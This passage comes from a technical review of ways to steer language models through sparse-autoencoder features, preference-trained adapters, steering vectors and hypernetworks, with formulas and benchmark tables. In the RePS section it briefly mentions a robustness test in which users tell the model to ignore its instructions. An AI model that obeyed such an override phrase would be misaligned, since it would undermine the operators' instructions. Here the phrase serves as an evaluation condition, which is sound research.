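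Only the top level of the policy uses human names, and the one category that Zhang and colleagues name is a "Language Network". The term comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who looked for the neurons in a model that matter for language tasks. It describes the function of a group of neurons very broadly. The individual neurons have no labels, and neither does the effect of scaling them. A log could therefore record that the policy scaled part of the Language Network by a certain amount, but not whether the edit concerned dates, honesty or the ending of a story. CRL's feature labels may be wrong about what an edit does, but they are specific enough to test.

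## Training an adapter on preferences and reading what it learned

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), from Ferrao and colleagues, can change many features at once, whereas Control Reinforcement Learning amplifies one labelled feature per token and learns from the score of a finished answer. Despite its name, FSRL receives no reward and learns offline from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

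Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a diagnostic tool. Preference training usually changes billions of weights, and nobody can read the result directly. FSRL freezes those weights and lets the same kind of training act only through labelled features. The researchers can then check which features the training changed, and so what the preferences encouraged.

### How the adapter edits features

The adapter is a single layer of trainable weights. It takes the activation h at layer 12 and computes z = Ah + b, which has one entry per SAE feature. A soft threshold then turns each entry into an edit:

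vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) × max(|zᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

Each feature has its own learned threshold τᵢ. The adapter raises the feature if zᵢ is above τᵢ, lowers it if zᵢ is below −τᵢ, and leaves it alone in between. The new activation is

h′ = h + D(ReLU(f + v) − f)

where f holds the current feature values and the columns of D are the feature directions. Because the decoder sees only the change in the features, any part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays as it was. The ReLU keeps feature values from going below zero, so the adapter can raise a feature that is off but can only lower one that is on.

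The earlier dictionary has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Feature values of 0, 0.15 and 2 give the activation (1.2, 1.75), at which the letter-writing model picks "Regards" 63% of the time. If z = (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) and every threshold is 0.1, then v = (0.4, −0.2, 0). The first feature rises to 0.4, the second falls by only 0.15 because it stops at zero, and the third doesn't change. The new activation is (1.6, 1.6), at which the two words are equally likely.

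For Gemma-2 2B, the dictionary has about 65,000 features and each activation has 2,304 numbers, so the adapter has about 151 million parameters. An earlier version of the adapter could only raise features. It reached a slightly worse loss than a version that could also lower them (2.71 against 2.60), and it changed 930 features per token instead of 360.

### The loss and the sparsity penalty

Meng and colleagues introduced Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) in 2024. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

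−log σ(β[log π(y₊ | x)/|y₊| − log π(y₋ | x)/|y₋|] − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. The square brackets hold the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Without the division by length, a long answer would score badly just for having more tokens. The margin γ asks for a clear gap, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to it.

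Ferrao and colleagues use β = 10 and γ = 5. If the edited model favours neither answer, the gap is 0 and the loss is 5.01. The loss is 2.58 at a gap of 0.25 and 0.69 at a gap of 0.5. The loss depends only on the gap, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops more. SimPO has no KL penalty or reference model to discourage this.

The full objective adds α Σ|vᵢ| to the loss, which pushes most edits to exactly zero. The adapter for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B changed an average of 95 features per token with α = 0.1, and the adapter for Gemma-2 9B changed 58 out of about 16,000 with α = 0.01. A log with dozens of edits per token is much harder to read than a log with one, so the analysis relies on totals over large categories of features.

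The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts and model answers. In the version used here, a reward model scored the answers, so FSRL shows what those scores encourage, which may differ from what people want.

### The comparison with low-rank weight updates

Ferrao and colleagues argue that FSRL can express the same kind of change as a LoRA. The soft threshold is made of straight segments. As long as no entry of z crosses a threshold, the edit is a linear function of the activation plus a constant:

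h′ = h + DMAh + constant

Here M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each feature that the adapter changes and a 0 for every other. Suppose a later layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix U. Then

Uh′ = (U + UDMA)h + constant

This gives the same result as leaving the activation unchanged and adding UDMA to the weights. The rank of UDMA is at most the number of changed features, because M has only that many nonzero entries. A LoRA also adds a matrix of limited rank to the weights, but it adds the same one for every token, whereas in FSRL M changes with the activation.

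Zeng and Lee proved that LoRA can turn one model into another with the same architecture if its rank is high enough. Ferrao and colleagues say that FSRL inherits this guarantee in principle, but the guarantee may require edits at every layer, and FSRL edits only one. Their proof also leaves out residual connections and the ReLU that keeps features from going negative. The argument makes it plausible that the adapter can fit preferences, but the training results are better evidence that it does, since the loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58 for the 2B model and from 6.09 to 2.46 for the 9B model.

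### How the features were sorted

The analysis depends on identifying which features concern style and which concern alignment. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, has a machine-written explanation of each one. DeepSeek V3 used these explanations to classify each feature as related to alignment or not, and separately as related to style or not. The alignment category covers ethics, honesty, flattery, harmful content, bias and refusals. The style category covers punctuation, lists, headings, code layout, length and markers of tone. The classification cost about $20.

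One of the researchers then labelled 300 explanations for each category and model without seeing DeepSeek's answers. The table uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns come from Ferrao and colleagues' reported counts.

| Model | Category | Agreement | MCC | DeepSeek's picks that the person confirmed | The person's picks that DeepSeek found |
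|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Alignment | 84.7% | 0.448 | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Style | 90.0% | 0.764 | 93% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Alignment | 88.3% | 0.548 | 53% | 71% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Style | 83.7% | 0.461 | 82% | 34% |

Nearly half of the features in the alignment category probably don't belong there. For the 9B model, DeepSeek also missed about two thirds of the style features that the person found. DeepSeek and the person both judged only the written explanations, so their agreement doesn't show that an explanation fits its feature.

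### What the adapter learned

The adapter shifted the mix of active features toward style and away from alignment. In the 2B model, style features rose from 19% of active features to about 50% (a relative increase of 155%), while alignment features fell from 23% to 13% (a relative decrease of 44%). In the 9B model, style rose from 12% to 42% (up 256%) and alignment fell from 19% to 9% (down 54%).

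Alignment's share fell partly because the shares have to add up to 100%. At 2B, adding enough style features to bring their share to 50% would by itself cut alignment's share by 37%. At 9B, the same effect accounts for 34 of the 54 percentage points of the fall. The evidence that the adapter turned alignment features down is therefore weaker than the evidence that it turned style features up.

To find out which edits lowered the loss, Ferrao and colleagues set the adapter's edits in one category to zero and measured the loss again.

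| Model | All edits kept | Alignment edits removed | Style edits removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

They divide each increase by the number of features in the category. In the 2B model, which has 15,391 style features and 11,143 alignment features, removing the style edits raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as removing the alignment edits. For the 9B model, with 1,889 style features and 2,920 alignment features, they report a ratio of nearly 6, but the losses in the table give 5.5, and their sensitivity analysis starts from 4.83. In that analysis, they assume that misclassified features had no effect, which lowers the ratios to 21.7 for the 2B model and 3.1 for the 9B model.

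Counting every feature in a category is an odd choice, because the adapter rarely edits most of them. If the shares above describe the adapter's own edits, it makes about 47 style edits and 12 alignment edits per token at 2B, and each style edit matters about 13 times as much as each alignment edit. On the same assumption, it makes about 24 style edits and 5 alignment edits per token at 9B, and each alignment edit matters slightly more than each style edit. The adapter clearly relies on style at 2B. At 9B, style still matters more in total, but mainly because the adapter makes more style edits.

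### What happened to the rest of the model

Ferrao and colleagues compared FSRL with models fully fine-tuned with SimPO. They trained the 2B version themselves and used a public checkpoint for the 9B one. They also trained new adapters that could not edit the style features. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often a judge, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length.

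| Model | Version | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | SimPO loss | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | No edit | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 | 8.48% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Full fine-tuning | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | FSRL | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 | 0.98% |
| Gemma-2 2B | FSRL without style features | 42.34 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 3.90 | 2.93% |
| Gemma-2 9B | No edit | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 | 34.71% |
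| Gemma-2 9B | Full fine-tuning | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 | 2.74 | – |
| Gemma-2 9B | FSRL | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 | 0.20% |
| Gemma-2 9B | FSRL without style features | 40.49 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 2.62 | 5.57% |

At 2B, full fine-tuning damaged maths ability even more than FSRL did, so the adapter can't be the only cause. At 9B, the fully fine-tuned model kept its maths ability while the FSRL model lost all of it, even though FSRL had the lower loss. The FSRL model had learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones but could barely write useful answers of its own.

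The apparent gains on MMLU are doubtful. Cho and colleagues measured 52.06% for the unedited 2B model, so the starting score of 30.11% probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the answer format. If so, FSRL's 41.95% could be a loss relative to the unedited model.

The standard adapter's answers run words together, insert stray bold markers and sometimes switch to another language. The 2B adapter steered the same five features most strongly for questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s. The labels of those features mention legal proceedings, the start of a document and mathematical notation, which would not lead a reader to expect missing spaces between words.

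#### Retraining without style features

Without access to style features, the adapters produced more readable answers, but their win rates stayed far below those of the unedited models. GSM8K scores partly recovered at 9B but got worse at 2B. TruthfulQA scores improved by 4 points at 2B and by less than 1 at 9B.

Ferrao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sizes to how much each model uses its style features. These features account for 46–53% of total feature activation in the 2B model, depending on the benchmark, and 16–21% in the 9B model. The researchers suggest that the 2B adapter lost its main means of control and had to make cruder edits through other features, while the 9B adapter stopped interfering with maths.

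At 9B, removing the style edits after training raised the loss by 0.75, but retraining without style features raised it by only 0.16. The adapter could therefore lower the loss almost as well using other features. Some of those features may still represent style, because the sorting missed many style features at 9B.

#### The missing KL penalty

Ferrao and colleagues attribute the collapse in writing quality to SimPO's lack of a KL penalty. SimPO relies instead on a low learning rate to keep the model close to its starting point. This can work for full fine-tuning, but lowering the rate did not make the adapter's answers more coherent in early runs. They think the adapter widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers by pushing style features to extreme values, which overwrites the content needed for coherent text.

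This is plausible, but they did not test it by training an adapter with a KL penalty. In the three printed examples, the standard adapter's strongest edits have sizes between 0.22 and 0.51. It is hard to tell whether these edits are extreme because the paper doesn't give the features' normal values.

An earlier version of the adapter also complicates the explanation. It reached a loss of 2.60 at 2B, almost the same as the final version, and still scored 44.05 on GSM8K. Neither version had a KL penalty, but the earlier one used a different SAE, let feature values go below zero and changed 360 features per token instead of 95. The researchers replaced it because its SAE had no feature labels. One of these differences may account for much of the damage to maths performance, perhaps because with fewer edits, each edit had to have a larger effect. Training the final design with feature values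 allowed below zero would separate two of the possible causes.

### Whether preferences always lead to formatting

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found a different sort of style in the same kind of data. In *DSPA*, they choose the edits without gradient training. For each early-layer feature, they take the prompts on which it is unusually active and measure how much more often, on average, each late-layer feature appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. For a new prompt, they use these averages to find the 16 late-layer features most associated with rejected answers. They lower each one wherever it is active, by at most a fifth of the strongest feature's value at that token.

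They examined the 50 features their method would suppress most and the 50 it would raise most in Gemma-2 9B. GPT-5 mini sorted these features, along with 50 random ones for comparison.

| Category | Suppress | Raise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Discourse, such as hedging and polite openings | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure, such as lists and code layout | 1 | 5 | 6 |

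Wedgwood and colleagues contrast this with FSRL, which relied on structure. The two studies use different versions of UltraFeedback, different layers and different categories. FSRL's style category also includes markers of tone, some of which would count as discourse in Wedgwood and colleagues' categories. Both studies support the claim that these preferences reward presentation. However, Ferrao and colleagues compared style only with alignment features, while Wedgwood and colleagues also had a category for topic-specific content. The specific claim about formatting comes only from FSRL.

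Their model also remained capable. Gemma-2 9B rose from 4.39 to 5.02 on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores conversations, and from 60.0 to 60.6 on MMLU. Its AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 21.12 to 20.00. Using sparse features to follow preferences therefore doesn't have to damage a model. Suppressing only active features, and by a limited amount, may have prevented damage here.

### Learning to add and suppress a concept together

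Ferrao and colleagues also tried fixed vectors, made by subtracting the average activation for rejected answers from the average for preferred ones. The best reached a loss of 5.39, which is worse than having no preference between the answers in any pair. They conclude that a fixed vector can't represent such varied preferences. But they didn't train a vector on the loss, so the comparison doesn't show how well a trained one would do.

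Researchers have trained fixed vectors for narrower aims. In 2024, Cao and colleagues introduced Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), which trains a vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes the model favour one answer, and subtracting it makes the model favour the other. Two later methods change different parts of BiPO.

#### Reference-free Preference Steering

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO keeps the model too close to its original behaviour. For example, if the steered model should mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, the original model will assign a low probability to almost every suitable answer. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops that constraint.

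Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary reply y and a reply c that includes the concept. For adding the concept, RePS computes

Δ₊ = β₊ log p₊(c | x)/|c| − log p₊(y | x)/|y|

where p₊ is the probability after adding the vector at a randomly chosen positive strength. The weight β₊ is log p(y | x) − log p(c | x) in the unedited model, or 1 if that is larger. It puts more weight on the concept reply when the original model finds that reply unlikely.

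For suppression, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along the vector w:

h′ = h − (ReLU(h·w)/‖w‖²)w

With h = (2, 1) and the formality vector w = (1, 3), h·w is 5 and ‖w‖² is 10. The edit subtracts half of w and gives (1.5, −0.5), which lowers "Regards" from 27% to 12%. If h already points away from the concept, the ReLU gives zero and nothing changes. A second quantity, Δ₋, has the same form as Δ₊ but uses the probabilities after this removal and treats the ordinary reply as the winner. Training minimises

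−log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋)

so a single vector has to add the concept when present and take it away when removed. At test time, Wu and colleagues suppress concepts by adding the vector at a negative strength, which is a stronger edit than the removal used in training.

The RePS experiments used 72 pairs per concept to train vectors on Gemma models from 2B to 27B. At every size, a RePS vector added concepts better than one trained only to imitate the concept replies. On Gemma-3 27B, it scored 1.269 out of 2, against 1.228 for imitation and 1.547 for a prompt. Prompting was also better at suppressing concepts under ordinary conditions. But when users told the 27B model to ignore its instructions, which doesn't remove an activation edit, the RePS vector scored 0.734 for suppression and the best prompt scored 0.275.

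Neither RePS nor FSRL has a KL penalty, but only FSRL's output collapsed. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues test several steering strengths and choose one using scores that include fluency, while FSRL's adapter sets the size of its edits without any check on the generated text.

#### Sparse vectors trained on preferences

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, keep BiPO's loss and move the vector into an SAE's feature space. Their edit has the same form as FSRL's, but v is the same for every input. With p_v for the edited model's probabilities, the loss is

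−log σ(dβ[log(p_v(y₊ | x)/p(y₊ | x)) − log(p_v(y₋ | x)/p(y₋ | x))])

where d is randomly 1 or −1. When d is 1, the edit adds v and training favours the preferred answer. When d is −1, the edit subtracts v and training favours the rejected one. The paper calls the method reference-free, but the loss divides by the unedited model's probabilities, so that model is the reference. It simply doesn't need a second copy. The loss also has no sparsity penalty, so "sparse" describes the space in which v is trained more than v itself.

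The main test uses questions about everyday life in 15 cultural settings across five language groups. One version of each question names the country, and the other requires the model to infer it from the dialect and situation. For multiple-choice questions, Bounhar and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two versions, which is high only when both are high. Averaged over languages, this score rose for Gemma-2 2B from 26.7% to 41.2% with YaPO, compared with 30.7% for BiPO and 37.4% for a contrastive vector.

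The advantage does not hold everywhere. In written answers, BiPO did better in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO did better in Arabic and Hindi. In English, YaPO scored 6.39 out of 10, below the unedited model's 6.55. On Arabic multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2 9B, BiPO averaged 26.5%, YaPO 25.6% and the unedited model 24.1%.

YaPO's training loss also fell much faster than BiPO's. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner separation of concepts in SAE features. But YaPO's 2B vector has about 28 times as many entries as BiPO's, which could speed up training regardless of what the features mean. MMLU accuracy stayed within about half a point of the unedited model's 57.58%. This is reassuring about general knowledge, but MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't test worked maths solutions or open-ended writing, where FSRL did the most damage.

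### Reward models built from named concepts

If preference labels favour style, any method that fits them well will tend to learn style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. Changing the reward may therefore help more than blocking style features in the editor.

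*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits existing reward models. It uses 500 answers, each written with Markdown formatting and again as plain text, to find the ten SAE features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then sets those features to zero. In six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy by 7.3 points when a well-formatted wrong answer competed with a plain correct one, but only to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. When formatting favoured the correct answer, accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

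Other researchers build interpretable parts into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the reward from SAE features, so a person can trace a score to a few of them. *SparseRM* (2025) also selects features related to preferences, but found that their raw values alone carry too little information to predict preferences well. To address the problem of naming, *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen dimensions to stand for attributes such as length, flattery and confidence.

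Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, start from the names. Their reward model first scores an answer y on ten concepts, including correctness, honesty, safety, readability and verbosity. It then computes

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) cₖ(x, y)

where cₖ is the score for concept k and wₖ is a weight that depends on the prompt. The probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference in their rewards.

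Suppose answer A scores 1 for correctness and 3 for verbosity, and answer B scores 2 and 0. With a weight of 2 on correctness and 1 on verbosity, A wins 5 to 4. A person can see that verbosity decided the result and set its weight to 0, which makes B win 4 to 2. An ordinary reward model would give only the two totals. The concept names still need checking because of the concept leakage described earlier. The "correctness" score could carry information about formatting, and changing the weight on verbosity would not remove it.

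Labelling every pair for ten concepts takes a lot of work, so Laguna and colleagues request the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. On UltraFeedback, with Llama-2 7B as the encoder and five random seeds, this raised concept accuracy faster than requesting labels at random, while accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same. A GPT-4o judge supplied the concept labels, so any bias it has toward polished answers could carry over into the concepts.

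These results cover predicted concepts and preferences. Laguna and colleagues did not train a language model on the reward, so they have not shown that doing so would produce a model that favors style less. Researchers could use FSRL to help test this by relabeling the same answer pairs with verbosity set to zero, training a second adapter on them, and comparing how often the two adapters edit style features.

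## Training one editor to handle many concepts

Most of the methods described so far need a separate training run for each concept. Training a second adapter on relabelled preferences is manageable, but training thousands of them is impractical. Each run starts from scratch, so having a vector for formality does not speed up the search for a vector for politeness.

Sun and colleagues measured how much computation ReFT-r1, a method that trains one steering vector per concept, needs. Each vector took about 666 teraFLOPs, or 666 trillion arithmetic operations. Covering the roughly 16,000 concepts in AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, would take about 10.7 million teraFLOPs. Someone who types in a new concept also has to wait for training examples and then for the training itself.

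Meta-learning spreads the training effort over many concepts. An editor can learn a starting point that suits all of them, or it can learn to turn a written description of a concept directly into an edit.

### A shared starting point

Finn and colleagues introduced Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) in 2017. Let θ be the editor's parameters, such as the entries of a steering vector, and let Lᵢ(θ) be its loss on concept i. An inner loop takes one or more gradient steps on each concept:

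θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

An outer loop then moves the starting point to reduce the losses that remain after those steps, measured on fresh examples:

θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here α and β are step sizes, and the second gradient is with respect to the starting point θ. For a new concept, the researcher starts from θ and takes a few ordinary gradient steps on a small set of examples.

A good starting point can have a high total loss before those steps. Suppose the editor is a single number v, one concept has the loss ½v², and another has the loss 2(v − 10)². The total loss is lowest at v = 8. With α = 0.2, one step from 8 moves v to 6.4 for the first concept and 9.6 for the second, leaving a total loss of 20.8. MAML would start at 2, where one step moves v to 1.6 and 8.4, leaving a total loss of 6.4. The second concept's loss is steeper, so one step covers more of the distance to its minimum, and the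 starting point can be closer to the first concept's minimum.

The outer gradient takes a lot of compute because it has to pass through the inner step, which requires second derivatives of the loss. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) identifies compute and memory use as MAML's main drawback and describes Reptile, an approximation that uses less of both. Reptile takes several ordinary steps on one task and then moves the starting point part of the way toward the result, so it needs no second derivatives.

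Researchers have applied MAML to both preferences and rewards. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a task and proves that a model adapts to a new language faster from MAML's starting point than from the point with the lowest average loss. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, like the two bowl-shaped losses above, which deep networks do not generally have. *Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (2026) meta-trains a reinforcement learning policy that adapts to a new language or type of constraint in 5 to 10 gradient steps. The policy is used to produce structured output and does not edit activations. The studies reviewed here that edit activations use either meta-learning or reinforcement learning, but not both.

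### A map from description to edit

The other approach trains a hypernetwork H, with parameters φ, that reads a description c and outputs a steering vector. Training minimises

−Σ log p(y | x, h + H_φ(c))

where the sum runs over many concepts, and for each concept over prompts x and answers y that show it. All the concepts share φ.

In the two-number model, suppose H is linear and the descriptions "formal" and "brief" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). After training, H outputs (1, 3) for "formal" and (2, −1) for "brief". For a new description, "curt", with the embedding (0.5, 1), H outputs (2.5, 0.5), a vector it was never trained to produce. This works only if concepts with similar descriptions need similar edits. MAML depends less on that assumption because its examples of the new concept can correct a bad starting point. A hypernetwork that produces the wrong edit for an ambiguous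 description has no such examples to correct it.

### HyperSteer

Sun and colleagues built their hypernetwork, HyperSteer, from a copy of the model it steers. They kept the first 22 of 26 layers for Gemma-2 2B and the first 34 of 42 for Gemma-2 9B, and trained them. A small network converts the copy's final activation into one steering vector, which HyperSteer adds to every token's activation at layer 20.

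The three versions of HyperSteer differ in their inputs. One takes only the concept's description, so it produces the same vector for every prompt. Another takes the description followed by the text of the user's prompt. The third takes the description and, through extra attention layers, the steered model's layer 20 activations on the prompt.

The descriptions are machine-written labels for SAE features, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". HyperSteer uses the label but not the feature's direction. For each description, the training set has 72 prompts, each with a GPT-4o-mini answer that includes the concept. Training makes those answers more probable and uses no reward or rejected answers.

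The table gives AxBench scores out of 2, which combine a judge's marks for showing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. It covers 500 "seen" concepts, which were in the training set but are tested with new prompts, and 500 "unseen" concepts, which were not. The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, before the user's prompt.

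| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector per concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
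| LoReFT, one low-rank edit per concept | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |

Sun and colleagues' description of HyperSteer as on par with prompting holds only for seen concepts. For unseen concepts, which are the reason to build a hypernetwork, HyperSteer trails prompting by about 0.15 at both sizes.

HyperSteer does better against edits trained separately for each concept. Its best version scored higher on unseen concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it was trained on. These scores come from different sets of concepts, but the sets are probably similar in difficulty because prompting scored about the same on both. On the 2B model, LoReFT, which learns a more flexible edit, still scored higher than HyperSteer did on unseen concepts.

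The description-only version, like ReFT-r1, gives each concept a single direction, and the two score almost the same on seen concepts at 2B. Sharing one network across concepts therefore barely lowered the score there, and the rise from 0.512 to 0.742 came from fitting the vector to the prompt. The drawback of fitting it to the prompt is that a person can no longer inspect one vector for "legal terminology". Sun and colleagues generated 250 vectors for each of ten concepts. Vectors for the same concept were similar, but those for different concepts also resembled each other, which the researchers attribute to shared wording in the prompts.

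#### The number of training concepts

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts. Each doubling of the number of concepts raised scores on unseen concepts by about the same amount. At this rate, further progress would soon need more concepts than the benchmark has.

More concepts also reduced the training cost per concept. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer until its loss on ten seen concepts matched ReFT-r1's, and fitted the compute per concept, in teraFLOPs, with

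88 + 1,521e^(−0.0034n)

where n is the number of training concepts. The curve falls below ReFT-r1's 666 at about 280 concepts and levels off at less than a seventh of it. For a shorter list, separate vectors would take less compute. The comparison doesn't cover the cost of reaching a given score on unseen concepts.

Smaller tests suggest that generalising to new concepts requires a large network. Increasing the hypernetwork from 2 layers to 20 raised the score on unseen concepts from 0.549 to 0.623, while the score on seen concepts rose only from 0.707 to 0.733. Starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones also helped, especially on seen concepts. These tests used only ten concepts and one pass through the training data, so the differences are rough estimates.

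GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training answers and judged the results. When Sun and colleagues trained on answers from Gemma-2 2B instead, HyperSteer scored lower. They suggest that Gemma's answers may have been worse, or that GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores to text like its own.

### A separate edit at each token

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, kept the written description but replaced the single vector with a sequence of small edits. Their method, FLAS, uses one transformer block to compute a direction u from the current activation, the description c and the time t. It then repeats

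h ← h + (T/N) u(h, t, c)

The block edits the activation in N steps, three by default, and T sets the total strength. Each step starts from the activation that the last one produced, so the path can bend, and each token follows its own path. The block has 98 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2 2B, compared with 2.6 billion for HyperSteer. It runs again for every generated token, which slows generation by about half, whereas HyperSteer's extra computation happens before the answer begins.

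FLAS scored 1.015 on unseen concepts at 2B and 1.113 at 9B. Jin and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats prompting, whose scores of 0.762 and 1.091 they took from the HyperSteer experiments. Those experiments used a different set of unseen concepts, and the FLAS set has only 100. The lead at 2B is too large for this difference to matter, but the lead at 9B is only 0.022, smaller than the variation they measured at 2B from choosing a different 100 concepts.

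FLAS also improved with more training concepts. On the 2B model, it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. Using one step instead of three lowered its score to 0.837, still well above HyperSteer's 0.608, so the curved path explains only part of the difference between the two methods.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained both editors on 500 concepts with the same data and compared them with prompting. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B on 50 of those concepts, measured as changes from the unedited model on the judge's 0 to 2 scales. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

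| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Instruction loss, English | Instruction loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

In English, FLAS added the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but its answers lost six times as much relevance to the user's instruction. In other languages, its concept gain fell by more than half. HyperSteer kept its concept gain but did more damage to the answers. FLAS was trained here on 500 concepts, far fewer than it needed to overtake prompting in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so a version trained on 16,000 might do better. But both editors transferred poorly to languages that a prompt handled easily, even for concepts they had trained on.

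Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples per concept. On the 9B model, HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while FLAS needed more. Someone with many concepts but little data for each might therefore do better with HyperSteer.

### The same idea in image generation

Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, provide a cleaner test of what a learned map loses. Their hypernetwork steers image generators toward visual styles such as "Van Gogh style". It reads an embedding of the description from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, and outputs a scale w and a shift b for each activation:

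a′ = (1 − λ)a + λ(wa + b)

The strength λ runs from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which applies the full edit. The main comparison is with LinEAS, which fits the same kind of edit separately for each concept.

HyperTransport and LinEAS produced the requested style about equally well on 158 concepts that were not used to train the hypernetwork. With the generator DMD2, HyperTransport scored 0.280 on an automatic measure of style and LinEAS scored 0.278. HyperTransport preserved the original prompt's content slightly less well, scoring 0.416 against 0.431. It took 0.26 seconds to produce an edit, while LinEAS took 936 seconds to fit one.

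Training the hypernetwork on 618 concepts took about 64 GPU-hours, compared with a total of about 170 to fit LinEAS to each concept separately. The hypernetwork therefore takes as many GPU-hours as fitting LinEAS to about 230 concepts. It is also about a thousandth the size of the generator, so a hypernetwork doesn't have to be as large as the model it steers. But the concepts were all global properties of an image, like style and colour, which may be easier to map than the varied concepts in AxBench.

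Because CLIP also accepts images, Maiorca and colleagues could replace the written description with a reference picture without retraining. The style came through less strongly, at 0.257, but a picture lets users specify a concept they can't easily describe.

### MetaSteer and preference training

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also trains once on thousands of concepts, but it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to learn from preferences without using a separate reward model or sampling answers.

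DPO starts from the usual aim of maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. If π₀ is the original model, the policy π that achieves this makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

As in the reward models described earlier, the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The last term is the same for both answers and cancels, leaving the loss

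−log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x))])

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected one's by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31. BiPO uses a loss of this form to train a steering vector, while MetaSteer uses it to train weights.

#### How the model knows which concept to follow

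In every layer, MetaSteer adds a rank-16 matrix to each of the four sets of weights that produce attention's queries, keys, values and outputs. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. The values carry that information, and the output weights add it to the residual stream. After training, the added matrices are the same for every concept and prompt.

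Each prompt specifies the concept to follow, with the user's request under the heading "Instruction" and the concept's description under "Steering Direction". The model processes the description like any other text, and the trained attention weights make the description more likely to influence the answer.

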